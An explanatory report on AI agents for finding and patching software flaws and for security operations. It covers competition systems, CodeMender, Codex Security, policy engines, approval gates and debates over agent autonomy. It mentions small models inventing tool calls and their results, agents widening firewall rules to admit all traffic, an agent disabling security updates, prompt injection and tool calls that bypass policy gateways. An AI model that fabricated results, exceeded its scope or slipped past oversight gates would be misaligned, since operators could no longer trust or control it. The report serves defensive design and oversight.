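RoboDuck puts the model first but restricts its agents quite tightly. Most of them could in theory manage with two general tools, one that writes files and one that runs any command. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains that the engineers decided against this because an agent that searches the Linux source code for "main", for example, might get back nine megabytes of text, far more than it can take in at once.

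The agent that answers questions about source code has three narrow tools, which look up a definition, find references to a name, and read roughly 50 lines around a given line. If a search finds too many results, the tool returns an error and suggests a more specific query. Choosing the tools took Theori longer than any other part of building the agents.

Theori compares an agent's task to a maze where each turn risks a dead end. Splitting the task into smaller ones and narrowing the tools removes many dead ends. It also removes some valid shortcuts, but Theori thought the gain in reliability was usually worth it. Other limits compensated for weaknesses in particular models. Theori required about a third of the agents to call a tool at every step, because some small models would otherwise invent a tool call and its result.

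RoboDuck and Buttercup are more alike than their labels suggest. Both divide the work into narrow tasks, and both accept a proof of vulnerability (PoV) only if it crashes the program. The main differences are that in RoboDuck, an agent chooses its own route within a task, and models propose where the flaws are.

### FuzzingBrain

The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, led from Texas A&M University, built a simpler system with more varied strategies. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu et al., 2025) describes 23 strategies, 10 for producing PoVs and 13 for patches. Each is a separate Python script that prompts models differently, and the system ran many of them in parallel on about 100 virtual machines. Trail of Bits guessed from an interview that about 90 percent of the system's PoVs came directly from model reasoning. Models also wrote over 90 percent of the system's code.

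A plain fuzzer ran alongside the strategies and shared a folder with them. Inputs that failed to crash the program stayed there for ten minutes as seeds. FuzzingBrain also used models for part of the checking. When two crashes looked different but might have the same cause, three models compared the reports, and the system discarded one crash if at least two models classified it as a duplicate.

If half the time had passed without a proof of vulnerability (PoV), FuzzingBrain could submit up to three speculative patches per task. Before submitting each one, it asked a model whether the patch was a genuine fix and fuzzed the patched program for 25 seconds, according to Zhang and colleagues. In total, it found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, patched 14, and finished fourth.

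The PoV scores offer some support for the model-led approach. Zhang and colleagues consider the Java scores the more reliable comparison, because the organisers released almost all the Java flaws early, when most systems were still working.

| System | PoV points, C | PoV points, Java |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| FuzzingBrain | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Atlantis | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| Buttercup | 31.0 | 21.3 |
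| BugBuster | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Artiphishell | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The two model-led systems came first and second on Java, where plain fuzzers did worst. Their lead over Atlantis may not mean much, because a bug kept Atlantis from working on any of the Apache POI challenges, which held 7 of the 23 Java flaws. Their lead over the other systems is more convincing. On C, where plain fuzzing could find three-quarters of the flaws, the two systems were well behind, although RoboDuck had stopped working before many of the C challenges arrived.

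RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain put the model first, yet each spent less on models than Atlantis or Buttercup. RoboDuck spent $11,500 on models and $20,300 on computing, and FuzzingBrain spent $12,200 on models and $63,200 on computing.

### CodeMender

The large AI companies have since turned similar designs into products. Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent built on Google's Gemini models, in October 2025. Popa and Flynn (2025) explain in *Introducing CodeMender* that the agent finds the cause of a flaw and decides how to rewrite the code. In one case, the crash report showed a memory overflow, but the cause was a mistake in how the program tracked nested XML elements.

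CodeMender's checks include fuzzing and differential testing, which runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. It also uses SMT solvers, which work out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. Another model checks the new code against the old for unwanted changes in behaviour. This gives weaker evidence than a crash or a failed test, because the judging model may make the same mistake about the code as the model that wrote the patch.

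CodeMender can also strengthen code that has no known flaw. In libwebp, a widely used image library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. The model chooses where the annotations go, and the compiler's checks provide the protection. Popa and Flynn say these checks would have made it impossible to exploit a 2023 libwebp flaw that attackers used against iPhones.

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Popa and Flynn do not say how many were submitted, so readers cannot calculate an acceptance rate. Even a high rate would be hard to interpret, because human researchers reviewed every patch before submission and maintainers never saw the ones the researchers rejected.

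In July 2026, Google released CodeMender in two forms within eight days that divide the work differently. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes the version for companies, in which a model searches the code for flaws. The agent then confirms each flaw by writing an exploit and running it in a sandbox before it writes a patch. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes the version for open-source projects, in which OSS-Fuzz finds the flaws and CodeMender only repairs them. This version covers memory errors in C and C++, and Google's engineers review every patch, though they call this temporary.

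Kilian and Ingram argue for keeping the fuzzer because scanners that rely only on agents often produce many false alarms, and because scanning a large codebase continuously with the best models costs more than most projects can afford. CodeMender's sandbox is one way to address the false alarms. The cost is harder to avoid, at least for volunteers who get OSS-Fuzz for free.

### Aardvark and Codex Security

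OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, published on 30 October 2025, presented an agent powered by GPT-5 that finds, validates and helps fix flaws. In March 2026 the company renamed it Codex Security and opened it to more customers. OpenAI's help page, *Codex Security*, states that the system relies on model reasoning and tools rather than fuzzing or matching code against known patterns. It works from a written threat model that describes what the application does and what could go wrong, and customers can edit this threat model.

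Before Codex Security reports a flaw, it tries to reproduce it in an isolated environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* reports that the tool can also test a suspected flaw against the running system if the customer has configured a suitable environment, and that this sometimes produces a working proof of concept. The other findings presumably rest on less direct evidence. The model also proposes a patch, which a developer can turn into a pull request, a formal proposal that someone must accept before the code changes.

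| Product | What looks for flaws | Automatic checks | Who approves the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender for companies | A model | A working exploit; tests and a model's judgement for the patch | The customer's developers |
| CodeMender with OSS-Fuzz | A fuzzer | A crash; a build, a replay and functional tests for the patch | Google's engineers, then the maintainers |
| Codex Security | A model | An attempt to reproduce the flaw in isolation | The customer's developers |

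ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* (2026) reports that the tool found 792 critical flaws in those 1.2 million commits, or about one in every 1,500, and that its false positive rate fell by more than 50 percent. The size of the fall doesn't show how high the rate still is, and nobody can work out how often the tool is right without knowing how many of the 792 flaws developers confirmed.

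One case from October 2026 is better documented. Calif, a security company, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another security company, Wiz, found the same flaw independently, which is good evidence that it was real. PHP's maintainers led the fix and release, and OpenAI and several other companies helped prepare protections before the flaw became public. The response took about two months.

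### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access

Anthropic's most visible restriction on Claude Mythos Preview was its decision in April 2026 to limit access to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. It had them use the model to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

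Skill at exploitation helps defenders mainly to confirm flaws, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Anthropic has continued to limit access with its newer models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. Limiting access does not test what the model proposes, so each organisation still needs its own checks on findings and patches.

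OpenAI and Google also restrict access. In July 2026 OpenAI published the code for Codex Security's command-line tool but kept access to the scanner restricted, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*.

Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, which covers the current Gemini 4 models, warns that the models' built-in safeguards may block requests to write an exploit or verify a flaw. When this happens, CodeMender retries with a model specialised in security, or with an ordinary smaller model if the customer has no access to the specialised one. Google Cloud says that verification works best with a specialised model, so customers without access may get the same search but weaker verification.

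### How much stronger models could replace

Theori's hope that better models will improve its system without extra work suggests that designers can also remove parts as models get better. Some evidence supports this. FuzzingBrain, which came from one of the smallest teams and had one of the simplest architectures, beat three more elaborate systems. Claude Code, which was not designed specifically for security, repaired about half the competition's flaws when Zhang and colleagues gave it the PoVs. Codex Security has no fuzzer. Theori is more cautious, and expects agent design to matter for the foreseeable future even as models improve.

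Zhang and colleagues, writing after the release of Mythos Preview, agree that stronger models leave room for simpler systems with more autonomy. But they argue that a system made only of models would still hallucinate and give different answers on different runs. They therefore think the methods AIxCC teams developed for combining models with conventional tools remain useful, even for systems built on stronger models.

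These two weaknesses are good reasons to keep a check that runs the program, because an imaginary flaw won't crash it and a real crash can be replayed however erratic the search that found it. They are weaker reasons to keep a fuzzer for the search, since fuzzing is random too. Kilian and Ingram's argument about cost is a better reason to keep one. Process limits look the easiest to drop, because Theori added several to make up for models that lost track of long outputs or invented tool calls.

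Conventional tools could also help models with long chains of exact steps. No finalist triggered either of two planted flaws in curl whose inputs had to pass through several encryption or encoding steps. Zhang and colleagues think the models' small errors added up across these steps, and suggest having tools verify the work. But the finalists used models from 2025, and newer ones may not need this help.

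The most direct way to test whether the tools help would be to run the same strong model on the same code with and without them. Google Cloud says that CodeMender's combination of model and tools gives better results than a model alone, but it offers no figures.

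## Security assistants whose actions pass through policies and approvals

A security copilot is a commercial assistant that investigates alerts and proposes or takes defensive actions. Defenders can rarely test these actions before they run on the live network, so the makers of these assistants rely on permissions and written rules, and leave the harder cases to a person.

Waiting for that person takes time, and attacks are getting faster. According to Microsoft (2026), a phishing campaign built on EvilTokens, a kit offered to criminals as a service, took about fourteen days in late 2025. More recently, comparable activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000.

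In Microsoft Security Copilot, the language model has no direct contact with the network. A diagram from Microsoft (2026) shows a security product sending a prompt to Copilot, where plugins process it before the model replies. Plugins then process the reply, and Copilot returns a response and a command to the security product. The model's output is only text until conventional software acts on it, so a check can be placed between the two.

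### One suspicious sign-in

In a password-spray attack, the attacker tries a few common passwords on a large number of accounts. If one of them works, Microsoft Defender, the company's suite for detecting and responding to attacks, can raise an alert that an account has been compromised. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent can investigate this alert, though its support for identity alerts is still a preview. Microsoft documents the process as follows:

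1. An administrator gives the agent an identity and a role. For identity alerts, the role lets it read security data and manage alerts.
2. The alert starts the agent automatically. The agent assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident, so that analysts can see what it is working on.
3. The model examines the evidence in Defender's identity and cloud application data, and decides whether the alert is a real attack or a false alarm.
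4. If it decides on a false alarm, the agent closes the alert. If it decides on a real attack, it marks the alert as a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst.
5. In both cases the agent writes an explanation of its verdict, and an analyst can look up the steps that led to it.

The agent never requests a containment action. With only the recommended permissions, it can't disable an account even when it concludes with confidence that an attacker is using the account. Closing alerts is the only consequential action it takes on its own. This changes nothing on the network, but if the verdict is wrong, an intruder keeps access to the account. Analysts could catch the mistake by reading the agent's written explanation, but a closed alert gives them one less reason to look.

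The strength of the limit depends on the setup. Microsoft recommends creating a new identity for the agent, but an administrator can connect it to an existing user account instead, and the agent then inherits all of that account's permissions. An administrator who chose an account with broad permissions for convenience would remove most of the limit.

If the verdict is a real attack, another Microsoft agent, the Identity Risk Management Agent, can help an analyst decide how to respond. It works in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and sign-ins. It reads sign-in logs and risk detections for up to 100 risky users at a time and suggests a remedy for each. Microsoft requires an administrator to approve every suggestion, and the agent does not support automatic remediation. Nobody can stop or pause a run once it has started, but this matters little because the agent only makes suggestions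 and cannot disable accounts itself.

Defender can also disable the account without anyone's approval, through a feature called automatic attack disruption. Microsoft introduced it in 2023 to isolate devices, disable compromised accounts and block malicious internet addresses while an attack is in progress. Microsoft attributes the decision to a set of purpose-built models and detectors, so it does not come from a general assistant.

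Microsoft thus lets the general language model judge a sign-in but not act on it, while narrower detectors can act immediately. This division is sensible if the detectors make fewer mistakes, or more predictable ones, but a product manual is not evidence that they do.

According to Microsoft, Defender's incident page includes a summary of every automatic action and the accounts and devices it affected. Microsoft says the separate Action center lists automatic and manual actions together, and analysts can use it to re-enable a blocked account or release a device. They can reverse some actions with a single click on "Undo". This restores access, but it can't recover lost working time or complete a payment that failed in the meantime.

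Administrators can also exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft advises against this because it makes the protection less effective. The accounts an organisation can least do without, such as the finance director's, are often the ones attackers most want to take over. But an exemption is the only limit here that a customer can set in advance and rely on. The other safeguards work only if the detectors are right or someone quickly notices that they were wrong.

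### A policy engine at work

Neither of Microsoft's two agents includes a step in which a model proposes a containment action and a written rule determines whether it runs. The best account of that step is in InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, in which an engineer describes a security platform for a 5G core, the central part of a mobile phone network, which routes customers' traffic. The platform appears to be the one described in CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026). The French telecoms company Orange was still rolling out that platform in June 2026.

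The platform divides the work among several narrow agents. A conventional anomaly detector first discards routine events, so the language models receive only unusual ones. A triage agent classifies these, and a response agent proposes a containment action. The response agent can read from the tools that would carry out the action but can't operate them. It submits its proposal to a reviewer agent, which passes it to Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, and follows OPA's decision.

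The safety rules are written as code in OPA, so the team can test them and track changes. The engineer is emphatic that they do not belong in a prompt, where a model would have to interpret them again each time.

Each request is a short form. It names the kind of action and the piece of equipment it would affect. It also gives the share of customer traffic that would suffer if the action went wrong, known as the blast radius, along with the agent's confidence in its own proposal and whether the action is reversible. In words, the published rule runs:

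1. Reject a configuration change if the reviewer has not validated it.
2. Otherwise, if the equipment is on the list of sensitive elements, ask a person.
3. Otherwise, reject the action if its estimated blast radius is over the limit for that kind of action.
4. Otherwise, run the action if it is reversible and the agent's confidence reaches the minimum for that kind of action.
5. In every other case, ask a person.

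For containment, the example limits are a blast radius of 0.2, which the name of the field suggests is a percentage of customer traffic, and a minimum confidence of 0.9. Deploying a new detection rule is less risky, so it has looser limits of 0.5 and 0.7. The team keeps these numbers in a separate file and can tighten them without touching the rule. Here is how the rule would treat five invented requests, all for reversible actions:

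| Requested action | Equipment | Estimated blast radius | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.95 | Runs |
| Containment | Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.80 | Goes to a person |
| Containment | Ordinary | 0.4 | 0.95 | Rejected |
| Containment | Sensitive | 0.4 | 0.95 | Goes to a person |
| A kind of action with no limits on file | Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.95 | Goes to a person |

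The last request can't run automatically because the engine has no limits to compare it with, so it fails the fourth step and moves to the fifth. The order of the steps produces an odd result in the middle rows, where the same oversized action goes to a human if it targets sensitive equipment but is refused outright if it targets ordinary equipment. According to the article, oversized actions go to an analyst, but the published code rejects them. The code is an illustration, so the slip probably did no harm, but rules of this kind are evidently hard to get right. The engineer admits to underestimating the work, and needed several rounds with the security team to settle the blast-radius limits in particular.

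A second policy engine, Kyverno, checks actions that change the platform's own software and can refuse a change that OPA has already approved. It checks the change itself, regardless of the reasons for it. One of its rules refuses any software package from outside the company's own registry. Another refuses any network rule that would admit traffic from every source. Agents tend to produce such network rules when asked to fix a connection problem, because widening access far enough does technically fix it.

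When the platform sends a request to a person, it attaches the agents' full reasoning. Each task keeps a tracking number from the first alert to the final action, so an engineer can later reconstruct which agent made each request and what the policy engine returned.

### What a rule can and cannot guarantee

A rule like this can guarantee that an unlisted action does not run solely because the model proposed it. The same request also gets the same decision every time, however persuasive the model is. This matters because security agents read a lot of text that attackers can write, including emails, web pages and log entries. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker may hide instructions in that text in the hope that the model will follow them.

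Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026), published on 23 November, builds a reference architecture around this guarantee. The design is called the Autonomous Cyber Defense Framework and, according to the paper, is neither a Microsoft product nor an official Microsoft framework. Its central principle is to keep authorisation outside the language model. Agents gather signals, connect them into an incident and recommend a response. A fixed policy then scores the risk, using the agents' analysis as supporting evidence. Only actions on the approved list for that level of risk can run, and a person has to approve the most consequential ones. The system records the decision, any approval and the outcome.

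The framework is a proposal with no results to support it. Its author recommends starting with simulated data and measuring both how useful the agents are and how often they would have done something unsafe.

The guarantee depends on every action going through the policy engine. In one design Microsoft describes, each agent calls a central service before it uses any tool and receives one of four fixed answers: allow, deny, require approval or mask. If an agent reaches its tools by another route, this service does not check the action. Microsoft's *ADR 0026* (2026), a design proposal from May, addresses such a gap in the company's Foundry platform, where requests to the model passed through a central policy gateway but the agents' tool calls could bypass it.

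A policy engine also cannot guarantee that a permitted action is wise. In the telecoms platform, the response agent estimates the blast radius and its own confidence. These estimates have some basis, since the agent can consult an equipment inventory and a network map. But if it estimates that a containment action will affect 0.1 percent of traffic and the true figure is 5 percent, the action still runs, because the rule compares only the estimate with the 0.2 percent limit. The gate also depends on the agent's confidence, so a confident mistake passes more easily than a correct proposal the agent is unsure about.

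Part of the design avoids the problem. The kind of action determines whether it is reversible, so the agent does not estimate this, and only the reviewer can mark a configuration change as valid. There is no similar independent source for the blast radius. With hindsight, the engineer would add a second reviewer to check after each action whether it had the expected effect, and would use the findings to adjust the policy. A bad estimate would still affect the first customers, but this check might catch it before it affected others.

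Rules also depend on the organisation's records. A list of sensitive equipment protects only the equipment that someone has added to it. According to Microsoft's reference architecture, complete data also matters more for the agents than a sophisticated model. If the identity logs have gaps or the list of machine owners is out of date, an agent can give a precise but wrong answer, and the policy engine cannot detect the error.

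### Gates that use another model

Some designs have a second model judge each action, because written rules don't account for what the user wanted. *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026), a contributor's demonstration on a Microsoft community blog, describes an agent that is told to refund a damaged $45 item but proposes a refund of $450. A rule allowing any refund under $500 would let this through, but a model given both the instruction and the proposal could detect the error.

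The demonstration uses Microsoft-Decision-1, a model that answers closed questions with probabilities and writes no text. Before each action, the gatekeeper sends the model the user's task, what the agent has read so far and the proposed action. It then asks the model five questions, including whether the action is within the task, whether it is destructive and whether it seems to come from injected instructions. Ordinary code compares the probabilities with fixed thresholds and allows the action, asks a person to decide or blocks it.

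The thresholds are as fixed as any rule in OPA, but they apply to a model's assessment. Microsoft reports that the model's answers rarely change when someone rewords or reorders the options. A consistent answer can still be wrong, so this gate can't guarantee that a particular action will never run.

In Google Cloud's reference architecture for agents that work with Google Security Operations, its platform for collecting and investigating alerts, the agents reach the platform's tools through a server that Google manages. This server determines which tools are available, so it works as a basic execution gate. A service called Model Armor also automatically screens the interactions between users and the managed agents. This screening is a different kind of limit, because a request to isolate the wrong server may contain nothing suspicious in its wording. Deciding whether to isolate that server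 takes a rule about servers or a person who knows what it does.

### How the products compare

The systems differ most in what they may do before a person gets involved.

| System | What it may do alone | What a person decides | What it cannot do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Alert Triage Agent, for identity alerts | Read evidence, give a verdict, close false alarms | How to respond to a real attack | Contain anything, if it has only the recommended permissions | Role permissions |
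| Identity Risk Management Agent | Investigate risky users and suggest remedies | Every remedy | Apply a remedy without approval | A fixed approval step |
| Automatic attack disruption | Isolate devices, disable accounts, block addresses | Whether to undo an action | Automatically contain anything the customer has excluded | The exclusion list |
| Telecoms platform | Small, reversible actions in which the agent is confident | Actions on sensitive equipment, and those that are irreversible or uncertain | Exceed the blast-radius limit on ordinary equipment, or make an unvalidated configuration change | Policy engines |

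Permissions or written rules, not a second model, enforce the limits in all four systems. The two agents built on general language models have the least power to act, except for the telecoms platform, whose builders also put the most work into the policy.

The limits may change. Microsoft expects the triage agent to support more kinds of alert over time, and it announced further changes to Defender in November (*Ignite 2026*, 2026). Some of its other agents already have wider permissions. For example, Microsoft documents an agent for managing applications in Entra whose role covers disabling applications and sending emails.

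Product labels are a poor guide to how much a security assistant can do without approval. In *Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), bfilar complains that vendors use "autonomous" for products that still need a person to approve every action, and argues that the customer grants autonomy based on evidence, whatever the vendor calls the product. D3 Security's sales page *Morpheus for Microsoft Sentinel* describes a product with four levels of autonomy, only the highest of which is called Autonomous. Each action has an approval policy that applies at every level, so a buyer would learn more from that policy than from the name of the level.

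Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud services, needs a person's approval before it changes a live system. After running it for a year, Microsoft concluded that restricting an agent was "only half the answer", because the agent also needs enough authority to finish the job. People disagree about how much authority it should have.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

An organisation with several such products can easily lose track of what each may do. Lenny Zeltser, who created a widely used toolkit for analysing malicious software, proposes in *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) recording these permissions in one table, with a row for each task in which an agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. He cites a survey in which 39 percent of organisations described their use of generative AI for security as informal, with no policy.

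The matrix sets authority separately for each kind of action. An agent that clears phishing messages out of mailboxes can safely read every mailbox, for instance, but one wrong deletion may destroy a legitimate message for good. Zeltser divides actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each a level. A shorter version of the guide, published by SANS, a security training organisation, defines the levels as follows:

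| Level | Name | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | A person does all the work |
| L1 | Advisory | The AI recommends an action, and a person carries it out |
| L2 | Supervised | The AI acts once a person has approved the action |
| L3 | Conditional | The AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| L4 | Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person audits it afterwards |

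The largest step is from L2 to L3, where the agent first acts without approval for each action.

Zeltser classes an action as a write if the agent could reverse every change itself, in the same system and with the authority it already has, and as a delete if it couldn't. Restoring a saved copy doesn't count as a reversal. Isolating a computer is a write because the agent can reconnect it. Stopping a program is a delete because it erases the contents of the program's memory, which may be the only evidence of what an intruder did. Quarantining a file is also a delete, because getting it back depends on a stored copy that the security product will eventually discard.

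Under this test, disabling the account after the suspicious sign-in is a write, and resetting the password is a delete if the agent can't restore the old one. That seems backwards in practice, since a new password is a minor nuisance and a disabled account can stop someone working. Zeltser allows for this by having the security team weigh the blast radius as well as reversibility when it decides which actions need approval.

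Each row also names the person who is accountable for the agent, the point at which someone can approve or reverse an action, the remaining risk, and the events that would reopen the decision. In Zeltser's sample row for isolating computers, which uses invented values, the agent starts at L2 and an analyst approves every isolation. After a quarter of accurate isolations, the security team's manager may raise the agent to L3. It could then isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own if the detection was high-confidence. Isolating a server or a sixth workstation would still need approval. Two false isolations in a quarter would keep the agent at L2 or return it to that level.

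A quarter without errors is weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. If an agent is wrong in 5 percent of cases and proposes 20 isolations in a quarter, the chance that all 20 are right, and that it is therefore promoted, is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The record also has to include proposals that the analyst refused. Otherwise it measures how well the agent and the analyst do together, although the agent will act without the analyst once promoted. Zeltser's advice on logs would meet this need, since he recommends that each entry show what a person approved or blocked.

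Every row expires on a set date. All levels above L2 then drop to L2, even for reading, until the person responsible renews the row. A change of model also reopens the decision, because the authority was based on the old model's behaviour and the new one may behave differently. For agents that read text from outside the organisation, Zeltser recommends L2 or lower for any action that would be costly or hard to reverse, or tighter limits on what the agent can access. He also recommends that a person inspect each run of a script if nobody can predict its effects, because an agent that may run a script can do whatever the script does.

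Agents that close alerts on their own could use a safeguard from the sample row for bug reports. In that row, the agent closes exact duplicates without approval, and a person checks a sample of the closed reports each week in case a real one was closed by mistake. The same check would suit Microsoft's triage agent, because real alerts that it mislabels as false alarms are otherwise easy to miss.

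To enforce the matrix, someone has to turn each row into permissions and approval steps. Zeltser warns that few of the products agents connect to can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. An email system, for example, might offer the agent full access to a mailbox or none. If an agent works on several tasks under a single identity with all its permissions, the loosest row would apply to every task. Zeltser proposes a separate identity for each task, with the agent unable to choose between them. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a level, he recommends lowering it to one the team can enforce.

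## How much authority to give an agent on a live network

An organisation can record an agent's authority in Zeltser's matrix, but it still has to decide how much to grant. Government cyber agencies mostly advise starting with very little and adding to it slowly. Some security companies and practitioners object that an agent that has to wait for a person will be too slow to stop attack software that acts on its own.

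### The case for caution

The fullest official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate, which includes Australia's cyber security agency, wrote it with its counterparts in the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand). CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced it on 1 May.

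The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to give each agent the minimum access its task needs, known as least privilege. An agent can gain more freedom in stages as people learn how it behaves. A person should approve in advance any high-impact action and any action where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions these are. This is sensible, since an agent that misjudges an action could easily misjudge the stakes too.

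An agent can do harm while following its instructions. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in its summary of the advice that an agent isn't ready to deploy if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what the agent does (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*).

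This advice applies to all agents, including those that handle invoices. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, applied the argument to defence in *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 post on the agency's blog. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker's exploit either works or fails, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's view that automated tools handle such clear signals well. In the terms used for code repair, this signal gives the attacker a strong oracle. Defensive work often has no equally clear signal, which leaves the defender with a weak oracle or none.

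Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker who fails can usually try again, but a defender's mistake affects the system the defender is trying to protect. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down the VPN, the encrypted link staff use to connect from outside, and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. He notes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same. He therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it.

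The blog post lists five factors for judging how risky it is to automate an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one office laptop would be low-risk on all five. Adding a rule to a company's main firewall would be high-risk on most of them, even though an engineer can delete the rule in seconds. Chismon suggests starting with tasks such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. He thinks the problem of making autonomous defensive action safe enough to deploy is still unsolved.

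The NCSC's interim advice also warns against relying only on the safeguards built into a model, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Where a failure would do more harm than the organisation can accept, the agency suggests adding other controls, such as classifiers and deterministic provers, which apply fixed logic and give the same answer every time. It also warns against relying on prompts alone. A long-running agent may lose important instructions when its software compresses earlier text to make room for more. A policy engine keeps its rules outside that text, so compression can't remove them.

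The NCSC's advice that agents should always work inside a sandbox is hard to apply to network defence, because an agent that isolates machines has to be able to reach them. A sandbox can limit which systems the agent contacts, but it can't make the agent's actions on those systems harmless, so a defensive agent still needs rules about which actions it can take.

### The case against approving every action

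The Five Eyes agencies advise that an uncertain agent should stop and ask a person. This is safe when the agent pays invoices, because an invoice can wait until morning. During an intrusion, the attacker keeps working while the agent waits, so stopping is also risky.

Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said at the RSAC security conference in March 2026 that a human in the loop is "just too slow" for many defence processes when the attack comes from an agent (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*). He also said that a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. Google Cloud sells security products, and the figure describes an extreme case, but even a much slower attack could succeed before an analyst who is asleep can respond.

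Approval may also protect less than it appears to. *The Authority Gap*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, argues that people tend to trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgement, and that this automation bias cancels out much of the intended oversight. It recommends that people audit the rules agents work under instead of each action.

High volumes make the problem worse. If agents send an analyst 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks or other work. Companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026). In Defence Connect's *Cyber loyal wingmen*, Palo Alto Networks, another vendor, reports that 15 people in its own security operations centre cover 23,000 users and 85,000 customers, and it proposes giving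 agents delegated authority as the next step. A team that small can't examine every event, but the figures don't show how often the agents would be wrong.

The cautious side accepts part of this criticism. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists oversight fatigue and overreliance on AI among the risks to manage. Agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote it, and NCSC-NZ published its own edition, *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), on 12 August.

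An example with invented numbers can show how delay and poor review combine. Suppose 90 of every 100 proposals an agent makes are correct, and delaying a correct one for approval does 5 units of harm because the intruder gains time. Wrongly isolating a laptop does 1 unit of harm, and wrongly isolating a payroll server does 100.

| 100 proposals to isolate | Cost of waiting | Damage a perfect reviewer prevents | Damage prevented if the reviewer catches 4 in 10 errors |
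|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 450 | 10 | 4 |
| Payroll servers | 450 | 1,000 | 400 |

Waiting for a reviewer's approval is never worthwhile for laptops. For servers, it is worthwhile if the reviewer is careful, but not if she misses most of the agent's errors. Even then, letting the agent isolate payroll servers alone is unsafe, because wrong isolations would cause 1,000 units of loss. It may be better to stop sending the reviewer laptop cases, so that she has time to examine the server cases properly.

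Armed forces have the same problem. Breaking Defense's *Aussies grappling with AI's role in cyber threat decision making* reports remarks by Peter Anstee, a senior official in Australia's Department of Home Affairs, a civilian ministry. He said Australia's approach to military AI always keeps a human decision maker in the chain of steps leading to the use of force, but his government was still working out whether a person could decide fast enough during an AI-guided cyber attack. He didn't think cyber conflict was yet too fast for a person to step in, and said the thresholds for special cases were not well defined. His remarks appear to predate the 2026 guidance.

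The agencies behind the Five Eyes guidance include the Australian Signals Directorate and the US National Security Agency, which both belong to their countries' defence establishments. But the guidance lets "system designers or operators" decide when to require approval and names no rank or office, so it falls some way short of a military rule on who authorises automated defence.

Shiri Krebs, a legal scholar who spoke on the same panel as Anstee, thinks what a person can do matters more than whether they are present. Intelligence analysts she interviewed worried that relying on AI was eroding their skills. Security analysts who approve containment actions but seldom investigate incidents themselves could likewise become worse at spotting bad proposals.

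### The UK's Cyber Shield

The NCSC, whose own officer urges caution, is also planning one of the most ambitious uses of defensive agents. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes pairs of agents that would work across government networks and critical infrastructure. Red agents would probe systems for weaknesses, and blue agents would defend them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. The NCSC wants faster defence because it believes attackers can already use AI to cut reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes.

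Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects the agents to work within parameters set by the owners, government bodies or regulators, possibly without human intervention. People would therefore exercise most of their control before an incident. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists the functions Haigh thinks the system needs, including making safe, significant changes in real time and taking national measures such as blocking known malicious domains.

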